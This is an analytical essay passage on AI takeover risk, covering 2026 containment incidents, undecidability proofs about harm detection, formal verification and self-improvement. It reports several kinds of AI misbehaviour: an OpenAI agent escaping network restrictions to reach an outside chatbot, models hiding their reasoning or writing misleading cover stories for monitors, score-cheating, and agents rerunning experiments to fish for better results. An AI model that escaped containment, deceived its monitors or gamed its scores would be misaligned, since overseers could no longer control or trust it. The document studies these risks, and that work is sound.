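The next incident came on 20 September, when an OpenAI research agent was working on a task that involved finding information. It used the search tool it had been given, then tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot outside. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and that human reviewers received it three minutes later and stepped in. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones.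 It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, but ChatGPT kept running.

The agent seems to have used the internet to get an answer, not to gain freedom or power. This is a small example of the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, although a badly designed task might also explain it, since the agent may have had no permitted way to find the information.

OpenAI reported that the training process already penalised this kind of behaviour and that the agent did it anyway. This is more worrying than the escape itself. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one with more measures against misalignment. Soares had predicted that developers would respond to bad behaviour with retraining that hides the problem without fixing it. The September incident shows that a penalty in training isn't always enough to stop the behaviour, but it doesn't show that retraining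 has hidden the problem.

OpenAI has since made such an escape harder. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company had cut off live internet access during the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also has its strongest models test the barriers continually.

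### The unreleased models

Anthropic and OpenAI both have more powerful models than the ones they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate inside the companies about what to do with these models. Many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. The sources told Mills that the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

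Mills's sources described two problems. First, reinforcement learning makes models better at their tasks but also better at earning high scores by cheating. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which gives them a chance to notice a bad plan. But the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

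Some of the employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the most capable models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

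The report is hard to evaluate because its sources are anonymous and outsiders have no failure rates or test designs to examine, so they can't look for alternative explanations the way Rajamanoharan and Nanda did with the shutdown experiment. But the sources know the models much better than outsiders do, and neither company's reply denied the problem. The July and September incidents, which involved similar failures of containment, also make the account more believable.

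### Has the official judgement changed?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems at the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. But it also found that they had become better at working autonomously and that the risk of losing control remained, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

The events since February don't overturn that conclusion. To take control from humanity, a system would have to keep running while people tried to stop it, and gain enough power that they couldn't. Of Sienicki and Sienicki's six barriers, containment failed in these events but intervention worked. In September, people learned of the agent's behaviour within 20 minutes and ended its training. In July, the models broke into two companies' systems, but both companies kept operating.

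The conclusion is less reassuring now, though, because it described the systems of early 2026 and the companies have since developed much more capable ones. The incidents also show that models can sometimes get past the isolation developers rely on during testing, and that the victims may not notice. In September, OpenAI reported that it had found, in simulations, malicious instructions that spread from one compromised AI agent to others, much like a computer worm. It had seen no effects outside the simulations. If something similar happened among agents in real use, intervention could be harder because stopping one agent would no longer be enough.

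### What weaker systems can reveal about stronger ones

An AI system, unlike a bridge under a load test, might behave differently because it is being tested. The deceptive system Carlsmith describes behaves well until people can no longer correct it. A system too weak to take over would gain nothing by trying, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if it could succeed. No experiment can safely give a system a real opportunity to take control, because the system might succeed.

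Developers also train each generation differently, and new abilities can bring new failures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a few days after the September incident became public, calls for structured evidence of safety before any advanced training run continues. But OpenAI accepts that such evidence is hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability adds new complexity.

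Test results should still change people's minds somewhat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that powerful systems trained by today's methods would turn against their operators. An experiment then finds misbehaviour that is twice as likely if this is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, and the probability from 20% to 33%. If the experiment instead finds good behaviour that is half as likely if this is true as if it is false, the probability falls to about 11%. But if a dangerous system would recognise the test and behave well, good behaviour is equally likely either way, and the estimate should stay at 20%. Good results are therefore weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests.

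Misbehaviour in staged experiments should count for less than misbehaviour in ordinary work, because ambiguous instructions or a leading story could have caused it. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence. The OpenAI agents were among the most capable in the world, and they crossed boundaries that their developers had tried to enforce. This weakens Thorstad's earlier objection that the known cases of badly mislearned goals mostly involved very simple systems, and it should make people more confident that misaligned behaviour will persist in capable systems. The incidents are much weaker evidence for the extreme goals that Thorstad thinks a takeover would require, since the September agent was only looking for information.

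## Mathematical proofs: can an AI be shown to be safe?

Experiments cover only the situations that researchers think of, and a capable AI system may recognise them as tests. A mathematical proof can cover every situation. For example, it can show that the sum of any two even numbers is even, without anyone checking every pair. If engineers could prove that an AI system would never harm anyone, it wouldn't matter whether the system recognised its tests.

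Some computer scientists think it is mathematically impossible to prove that an AI is safe. Brcic and Yampolskiy collected many results of this kind in a 2023 survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*. The best-known ones derive from a 1936 theorem about whether computer programs ever finish.

### The halting problem

A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 soon stops, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. With other programs, it is much harder to tell whether they ever stop. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists, and mathematicians still hadn't proved it in 2025. Anyone who could tell whether the program stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

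The halting problem is to find one procedure that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists. If someone had written one, called Checker, we could write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program, uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if Checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if Checker predicts that it will run forever. Checker is wrong either way, so it can't be right about every program. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question like this *undecidable*, because no single procedure answers it correctly in every case.

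### Why nobody can build a perfect harm detector

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this result to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; their argument was published in a journal in 2021). They imagine a procedure called Harm that determines whether running a program on a given input will harm people. For an AI system, the input is the state of the world. A second procedure would block harmful programs and let the others run. Their proof that Harm can't exist goes as follows.

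1. Suppose that Harm exists, always finishes and always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two lines. The first line runs T on I. The second runs HarmHumans, a program that injures people and takes a finite time to do it.
3. The first line can't hurt anyone, because T runs in isolation from the outside world.
4. HaltHarm therefore hurts people only if it reaches its second line, which happens only if T stops.
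5. Now use Harm on HaltHarm. The answer is "harmful" if T stops on I, and "harmless" if T runs forever.
6. Harm has now solved the halting problem for T and I, which could be any program and any input. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so Harm can't exist.

If T is a program that looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, HaltHarm hurts people only if the conjecture is false, so a perfect harm detector would have to settle the conjecture. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a computer can run, and conclude that no procedure solves the problem of containing it.

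Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result in 1953. *Rice's theorem* covers any property of what a program does, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof uses the same trick. Replace HarmHumans with a program that has the property, and the new program has it only if T stops. (This assumes that a program that never gives any output lacks the property. If it has the property, the proof swaps the two cases.)

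This theorem implies that no general procedure can tell whether a program is superintelligent, or even whether a password checker accepts only one password. It doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that correctly judges the safety of every program, but Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that it still allows one that is right about a particular program.

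HaltHarm itself is easy to deal with in practice. An inspector who read it would see a line that injures people and refuse to run it, without needing to know whether T stops. If T runs forever, HaltHarm is harmless and the refusal is a mistake, but not a dangerous one.

A cautious test of this kind has two possible results, "safe" and "not proven safe". Suppose a company has 1,000 designs, 600 of them harmless, and the test approves 50, all of them harmless. The test doesn't approve the other 550 harmless designs, so it isn't the perfect detector that the theorem rules out, but the company still has 50 designs it can use.

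"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained", by Alfonseca and colleagues, proves a much weaker result than its title suggests: no method can stop every harmful program without ever stopping a harmless one. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. This definition excludes cautious tests, so a strategy that blocked everything would not count, even though it would keep people safe.

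They do consider programs that engineers design to be checked, but they think the necessary restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. To help with epidemics or poverty, it would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and not part of the proof.

### The busy beaver

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated their argument with a puzzle that people have since partly solved. A Turing machine is a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its rules determine what it does in each. The *busy beaver* problem is to find which machine with a given number of states runs longest before stopping when it starts with a blank tape. Machines that never stop don't count. The longest runs for one, two, three and four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107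 steps.

No general procedure can calculate these records. If one existed, we could tell whether any machine stops on a blank tape by running it for the record number of steps for its size. A machine still running after that would never stop.

In 2016 nobody knew the maximum number of steps a Turing machine with five states and two symbols could take before stopping. Researchers had found one in 1989 that stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but they couldn't prove that about 40 others ran forever. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that judging a superintelligence would be harder still, because it would be far more complicated.

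Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, describe how an online group, most of whose members had no academic post, settled the question. In spring 2024 a member released a proof that 47,176,870 is the record, written so that the proof-checking program Coq could verify it. The proof classifies 181,385,789 machines. Since no universal method exists, the group wrote many partial ones, each covering a large family of machines, and proved the last thirteen machines individually.

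One of the thirteen settles into an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. At a billion steps a second, a simulation would take far longer than the age of the universe to reach that loop. Alfonseca and colleagues had assumed that a harm detector would have to simulate the program it was checking, but a proof can sometimes establish what a program will do when no simulation could.

Experts had been too pessimistic about busy beaver problems before. Tibor Radó, who invented them, wrote in 1963 that even the four-state case seemed hopeless. Allen Brady published a solution in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state result.

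Larger cases may be hopeless. The six-state case was still open in 2025, and it includes machines whose behaviour seems to depend on very hard mathematics. A machine with 25 states can search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. For 748 states, the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, cannot prove what the record is.

AI systems are vastly larger than the six-state machines, but size is a poor guide to how hard a program is to check. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. seL4 has thousands of lines of code, but its engineers designed it to be verified, whereas nobody designed the six-state machines for any purpose. Neural networks resemble them in this respect, because training produces billions of numbers that nobody chose with a proof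 in mind.

### Building systems that must stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no method can check every possible AI system. They conclude that developers should design systems to be checkable, beginning with systems that are guaranteed to stop.

A basic neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then gives an output, so it always stops. If its input has *L* bits, there are 2^*L* possible inputs. A computer could in principle try them all and pass each output to a "judge", a program that determines whether an output is acceptable. The network's safety is then decidable, but nobody could carry out the check. An input of 1,000 bits, enough for about two lines of text, has around 10³⁰¹ possible values, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

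The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much either. A computer with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so the halting problem is technically decidable for every computer that people can build. But a million bits of memory have 2^1,000,000 possible states, too many to check one by one. Melo and colleagues add that checking one computer would take a much bigger computer, and checking that computer would take an even bigger one.

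Their more practical proposal is to run the judge on each output as it appears, and to replace any output it rejects with a dummy output that it accepts. This guarantees that the combined system never gives an output the judge rejects, whatever network is inside it and even if nobody understands that network.

Writing the judge is the hard part, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. It is easy to write one that blocks every email with an attachment, but one that blocks every email that might eventually lead a reader to do something terrible would have to predict what readers will do. If the judge is another AI model, the guarantee is only as reliable as that model's judgments.

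Agents make this harder. An agent runs a network over and over, using each output to choose the next input, and it may never produce a final result for the judge to examine. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. They also admit that stopping doesn't make a system safe. HarmHumans, for example, always stops but isn't safe. A judge that looks at one step at a time could also miss a harmful sequence, such as two purchases of chemicals that are dangerous only together.

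### Does it matter how a machine computes?

Fox doubts that Rice's theorem applies to the properties people care about. The theorem is about what a program outputs, while people may also care how it produces that output. Suppose two programs always give the same answers, but one briefly stores nuclear launch codes in its memory. Anyone watching the memory could steal the codes, so Fox wouldn't call that program contained.

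He also imagines an autonomous bus full of schoolchildren that has one second to avoid driving off a cliff. A program that finds the best answer after an hour has the same output as one that finds it immediately, but Fox thinks a machine that was nearly always too slow couldn't be moral. Rice's theorem doesn't distinguish between programs with the same output, so it can't rule out a procedure for recognising moral machines.

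He is right about this, but it doesn't make AI much easier to check. He accepts that if harm depends only on a program's outputs, as Alfonseca and colleagues assume, the question is undecidable. He also expects containment to be undecidable under his own definition, partly because a machine might talk someone into reprogramming it. The HaltHarm proof doesn't use Rice's theorem and only needs a harmless way to run T. Under Fox's definitions T might not be harmless, since it could write secrets in memory or take too long, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. The question is therefore still open, but there is no way yet to answer it.

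### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that checking one system isn't enough if the system can rewrite itself. The paper agrees that people can in principle check a single fixed, finite system. But a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no procedure can check a safety property across all possible finite systems, and nobody knows in advance which of them a self-improving AI will become.

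His main theorem is about update rules, which turn one program into the next. He proves that, for a wide class of these rules, no procedure can determine for every program whether an update will change whether it is safe. He infers that no procedure can determine whether a system known to be safe today will still be safe after its next update. If so, only a system that has stopped changing could have a lasting proof of safety.

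His own example shows that this inference doesn't follow. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input. The update keeps the program's answer to the input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input. Every updated program is therefore unsafe, so a procedure that always predicts "it will not stay safe" is always right. The theorem still holds here, but only because no procedure can always tell whether the *current* program is safe, which the inference assumes people already know.

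His conclusion is true for some update rules. If a harmless AI system can install any program as its successor, it might install HaltHarm, and predicting the result would again mean solving the halting problem. Engineers could avoid this by letting the system install a new version only if a fixed checking program accepts a proof that the new version has the safety property and will follow the same rule. Every later version would then have the property too, provided that the checker works and the proofs' assumptions are true.

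Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply if engineers limit the system to a small set of permitted changes, though the system would be less able to improve itself. If it had to prove each change safe, it would also miss safe improvements whose safety was too hard to prove. He regards unrestricted self-modification as part of what makes an AI general, so he considers a system without it narrow. By that standard, people aren't generally intelligent either, since they can't rewrite their own brains.

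He also proves that for any finite set of tests chosen in advance, there could be a system that passes all of them and misbehaves on every other input. The thin spike in Cross and colleagues' model of misaligned values works in a similar way. This theorem is a good reason not to rely only on tests, but it doesn't apply to a proof based on the program itself.

### "Disobey!" and four types of control

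In *On Controllability of AI*, an earlier version of his 2022 paper, Yampolskiy (2020) asks what it would mean to control an AI system. He describes four types of control, using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder |
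| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use a workout |

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. Suppose someone orders an AI system to disobey. If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it isn't following orders. He concludes that people don't control it in either case.

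The paradox resembles the one about Contrary, but it shows very little about control. If a sergeant shouts "Disobey this order!", no soldier can comply, but the sergeant hasn't lost control of the platoon. People want AI systems to follow orders that make sense and to ask about the ones that don't.

His other, more serious argument is that people with full control can give foolish or malicious orders, and an AI system that overrides those orders takes some of the control for itself. Further down the table, the passenger has better protection from their own bad orders but less say over where the car goes. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both control and safety.

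He is right that there is a trade-off, but people don't have to choose the same type of control for every decision. A passenger could choose the destination and keep the power to sell the car, while the car refused to stop on a railway crossing.

Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that only complete safety is enough when humanity's survival is at stake. That argument, like his comparison with a perpetual safety machine, depends on how risk adds up over time, which theorems about computability don't cover.

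### What AI can now prove about software

AI has recently made formal verification much cheaper. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that language models suit this work, even if they sometimes write nonsense, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately.

Progress has been fast. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?*, a newsletter from late 2025, reports that when language models tried to write code and prove it correct, they succeeded 27% of the time in the proof language Lean and 82% of the time in Dafny, which automates more of the work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude later took 11 days to put the theorem's proof into a form that a computer could check. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year project to do the same.

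Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. The libraries came from a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it unusual data, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

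EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 points at which existing tests feed data into the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program will not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own internal checks, provided that the processor and operating system behave like the mathematical models of them in the proofs. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could have tested them one by one.

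These results also count against Yampolskiy's claim that any controller must be at least as intelligent as the system it controls, and against Gumbau Mezquita's similar argument about AI supervisors. A proof checker has no general intelligence and couldn't have found any of Claude's proofs, but it can reject a faulty step however clever the system that wrote it. A weak checker can therefore enforce a standard on a much stronger system, if people can state the standard precisely and refuse to accept anything without a proof.

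### From "never crashes" to "harms no one"

Nobody knows how to state "harms no one" precisely enough for a proof. Memory safety is much easier to define. Roughly, a program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only the memory it is allowed to use. Engineers can apply that definition without knowing what the program is for.

Some proofs go further and show that a program does its job correctly. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report in Russian, Claude also proved that code in the Linux operating system for zlib, a method of compressing data, follows its published standard. The proof was possible because a precise standard already existed. Laws and moral codes define harm far less precisely.

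Even ordinary software has rules that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about errors that break these rules. Such errors rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect. Suppose a bank's website shows any customer's account to anyone who changes a number in the web address. The site might never crash or misuse memory, so a proof of memory safety wouldn't reveal the problem.

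A proof also needs a model of everything that matters to the result. The October proofs needed models of a processor and an operating system, which engineers understand well. A proof that an AI system harms no one would need a model of the people it talks to and what they might do next. The AI email assistants that blackmailed an executive in the experiment could have done so even if every program involved had been free of memory errors.

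The October proofs also concerned ordinary code, in which each instruction has a definite job. A language model's behaviour comes from the numbers that training produced. Engineers could prove that the software running the model never crashes without learning anything about what the model will write.

Formal verification may be more useful for containing AI systems than for proving that they have good intentions. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet through a gap in its network restrictions. Engineers can precisely define what it means for no data to leave a computer except through a given channel, and they might be able to prove that this holds. But the proof wouldn't stop an AI system from persuading a person to open another channel.

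### Which reading of "unavoidable" the theorems support

The theorems support a limited version of the verification claim, that no single procedure can correctly sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe ones. They don't rule out certifying a particular advanced AI. Nobody can do that at present because researchers don't know how to define safety precisely or prove it for a large neural network, but further research might solve both problems. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" in the sense of a mathematical proof of impossibility and in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that." Certifying a particular AI is so far impossible only in the second sense.

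The claim that some risk would remain is true, but these theorems aren't needed to support it. Even a valid proof would leave the risks of theft and faulty chips, and the engineers might have proved the wrong property.

These theorems don't support the near-certainty claim. Rice's theorem also implies that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it adds up a column of numbers correctly, but that doesn't make spreadsheets likely to get it wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, though they doubt that superintelligence would be as safe in practice. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question. Yampolskiy's claim that safe designs are a tiny minority would support near-certainty, but none of these theorems shows how common safe designs are.

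The theorems also don't show that people will inevitably build superintelligence. They may even be slight evidence against this, because a government that doesn't expect a proof of safety has a stronger reason to ban superintelligence.

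## Is AI's intellectual power unlimited?

Undecidability limits AI as much as it limits the people who inspect it, since a superintelligence couldn't build a perfect harm detector either. Physics and mathematics set many other limits on what any computer can do. Yampolskiy's first premise is that AI's intellectual power has no practical limit, and these limits count against that premise only if at least one of them is low enough to protect people.

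### How fast a computer could be

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, is therefore enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Today's AI chips perform a few trillion operations per joule. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, engineers could make chips about 100,000 times as efficient before reaching Landauer's limit. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle be even more efficient.

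The limit on speed is even further away. Another physicist, Seth Lloyd, calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, if a computer could use all its mass as energy. Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain. Lloyd's limit is more than 10³⁵ times higher, though nobody knows how to get anywhere near it.

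The speed of light becomes a limit sooner. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel around the Earth to the opposite side, and an ordinary processor completes about 200 million cycles in that time. An AI system spread across the planet would therefore have to leave many decisions to its local parts, which might then act on different information.

None of this would stop anyone from building a computer a million times as fast as the brain. By Carlsmith's estimate, a data centre with a million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would already be that fast. But it wouldn't be "a million times smarter" than a person, in Yampolskiy's phrase, because nobody has a scale for measuring that, and for some problems a million times as much computing makes surprisingly little difference.

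### Problems that stay hard

Suppose a planner has to choose which of 50 projects to fund, and can find the best set only by checking every combination. There are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion. In the time one computer takes to check them all, a computer a million times as fast could handle only 70 projects, because each extra project doubles the number of combinations, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million.

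Some problems have shortcuts that avoid all this checking. For others, called *NP-hard*, most experts believe no method is fast in every case. This would follow from the conjecture P ≠ NP, which no one had proved or disproved as of November 2026.

AI systems themselves proved two related limits that year. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discussed in a blog post called *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find approximate answers. Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard too.

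In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Suppose there are 20 workers and 20 jobs, and each worker can do only some of the jobs. Finding one way to give everybody a job is easy. All the ways can be counted by calculating the *permanent* of a 20 × 20 grid of numbers, which is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The determinant is a similar sum with just as many terms, but a shortcut reduces the work to a few thousand steps. The theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent that uses only addition and multiplication, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

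A superintelligence couldn't get around either theorem, but it could still do a lot within their limits. The Unique Games result applies to methods guaranteed to work on even the worst possible guest list, and most lists may be much easier. VP ≠ VNP applies to exact answers, and if no number in the grid is negative, known methods can quickly estimate the permanent as closely as anyone likes. An AI system seeking power would need only one plan that worked, not the best plan or a count of all the plans.

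Hard problems protect people best when the defenders choose which problem an attacker has to solve. For example, trying every possible 256-bit encryption key takes about 10⁷⁷ attempts. Even if each attempt used only the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature, the search would use more energy than the Sun gives off in ten billion trillion years. No amount of intelligence makes that search feasible. A clever enough attacker would instead look for a flaw in the encryption or persuade somebody to hand over the key.

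Chaotic systems such as the weather limit foresight in a different way. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Halving the error in the original measurements then adds one day of useful forecast. Forecasting ten more days ahead requires measurements about a thousand times as precise, and thirty more days requires about a billion times the precision. Politics may be even harder to forecast, because people react to forecasts.

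This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a superintelligence plans every step of a takeover years ahead, but a weaker reason to doubt that a takeover could succeed. A sailor can't predict each gust of wind but still reaches port by correcting course. An AI system could likewise revise its plans, and its human opponents would be no better at predicting the future.

### What AI could do by late 2026

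On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines long and written in the language Lean, whose community certified it as correct the next day.

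AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded on 41.3%, though it still fell short on more than half.

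The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own work. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models averaged 65% of the available marks. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in that round met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

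OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came 17 points behind Fable 5.2 in that test, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks evidently miss something that matters in real work. AI couldn't replace an analyst at a small research group, even though it could help prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years.

### Why checkable tasks are easier

A proof either passes an automatic checker or fails. If an AI system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 500 independent attempts give it a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the checker will find it. If the same system has a 1% chance of writing an excellent research paper, 500 attempts should yield about five excellent papers, but someone then has to find them among the rest. Developers can also use a checker's results to train the next model, but nobody has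 an automatic score for good judgement.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested open-ended research directly by giving agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and computing time for experiments. The human researchers who had written the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of the agents' papers received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

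The agents' mistakes were mostly failures of judgement. They tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults, but the agents responded by adding caveats and never fundamentally changed their approach after the first ten hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have graded more harshly as a result. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model and software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

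*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a more objective score. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as a recently published human method that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips. The better attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

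Newer models that had probably learned about the published method in training still failed to match it, so finding the right idea wasn't the only difficulty. Owen and Bye nevertheless call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The Remote Labor Index is some evidence against the word "growing", because AI has improved very quickly at freelance work, most of which a computer can't grade automatically. But a freelancer starts with a client's description of what to make, while a researcher has to decide what is worth making and notice when the answer was wrong. The agent in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) also had a clear goal from the start when it built a simple iPhone app and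 published it in Apple's App Store, with only one avoidable intervention by a person.

### When self-improvement leads to an explosion

AI's weakness at open-ended research may not last if AI can help fix it. Whether recursive self-improvement explodes or slows down depends on which of two effects is stronger. Each doubling of AI's capability makes research faster, but the next doubling may take more work because researchers have already found the easy improvements.

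Let *s* be the factor by which each doubling speeds up research, and *d* the factor by which the work needed for the next doubling grows. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, the *n*th takes

*T* × (*d*/*s*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that each doubling makes research twice as fast, so *s* = 2.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (1,000-fold) | Time for twenty doublings (a million-fold) |
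|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times as much | 4.5 years | 4.9 years |
| Twice as much | 10 years | 20 years |
| 2.5 times as much | 33 years | 343 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, so mathematically, capability would become infinite after five years. That can't happen, because a shortage of chips or electricity, or eventually the laws of physics, would limit growth. Growth would still be explosive if those limits were far enough away. In the bottom row, AI also keeps improving itself forever, but people would have centuries to adapt.

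Thorstad, who criticised the argument about instrumental convergence, gives several reasons to expect a slowdown in his 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. Good ideas get harder to find. Research has bottlenecks, so speeding up one part may leave the whole nearly as slow. Physical resources run out. Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He concludes that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given.

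One of his examples comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence for a slowdown than it seems, because the increase was spread over about 20 doublings, each needing only about 15% more researchers than the last. If AI research became harder at that rate, self-improvement would still accelerate as long as each doubling of capability made research more than 15% faster.

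Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is therefore more important than his point about ideas. Suppose AI did 80% of the work of AI research instantly, and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed. Research would be five times as fast, and improving the AI further wouldn't speed it up unless AI took over some of the remaining work. The experiments on open-ended research suggest that people still have to choose the questions and judge the results. Even if AI replaced every researcher, waiting for experiments to finish might still limit the speed of research.

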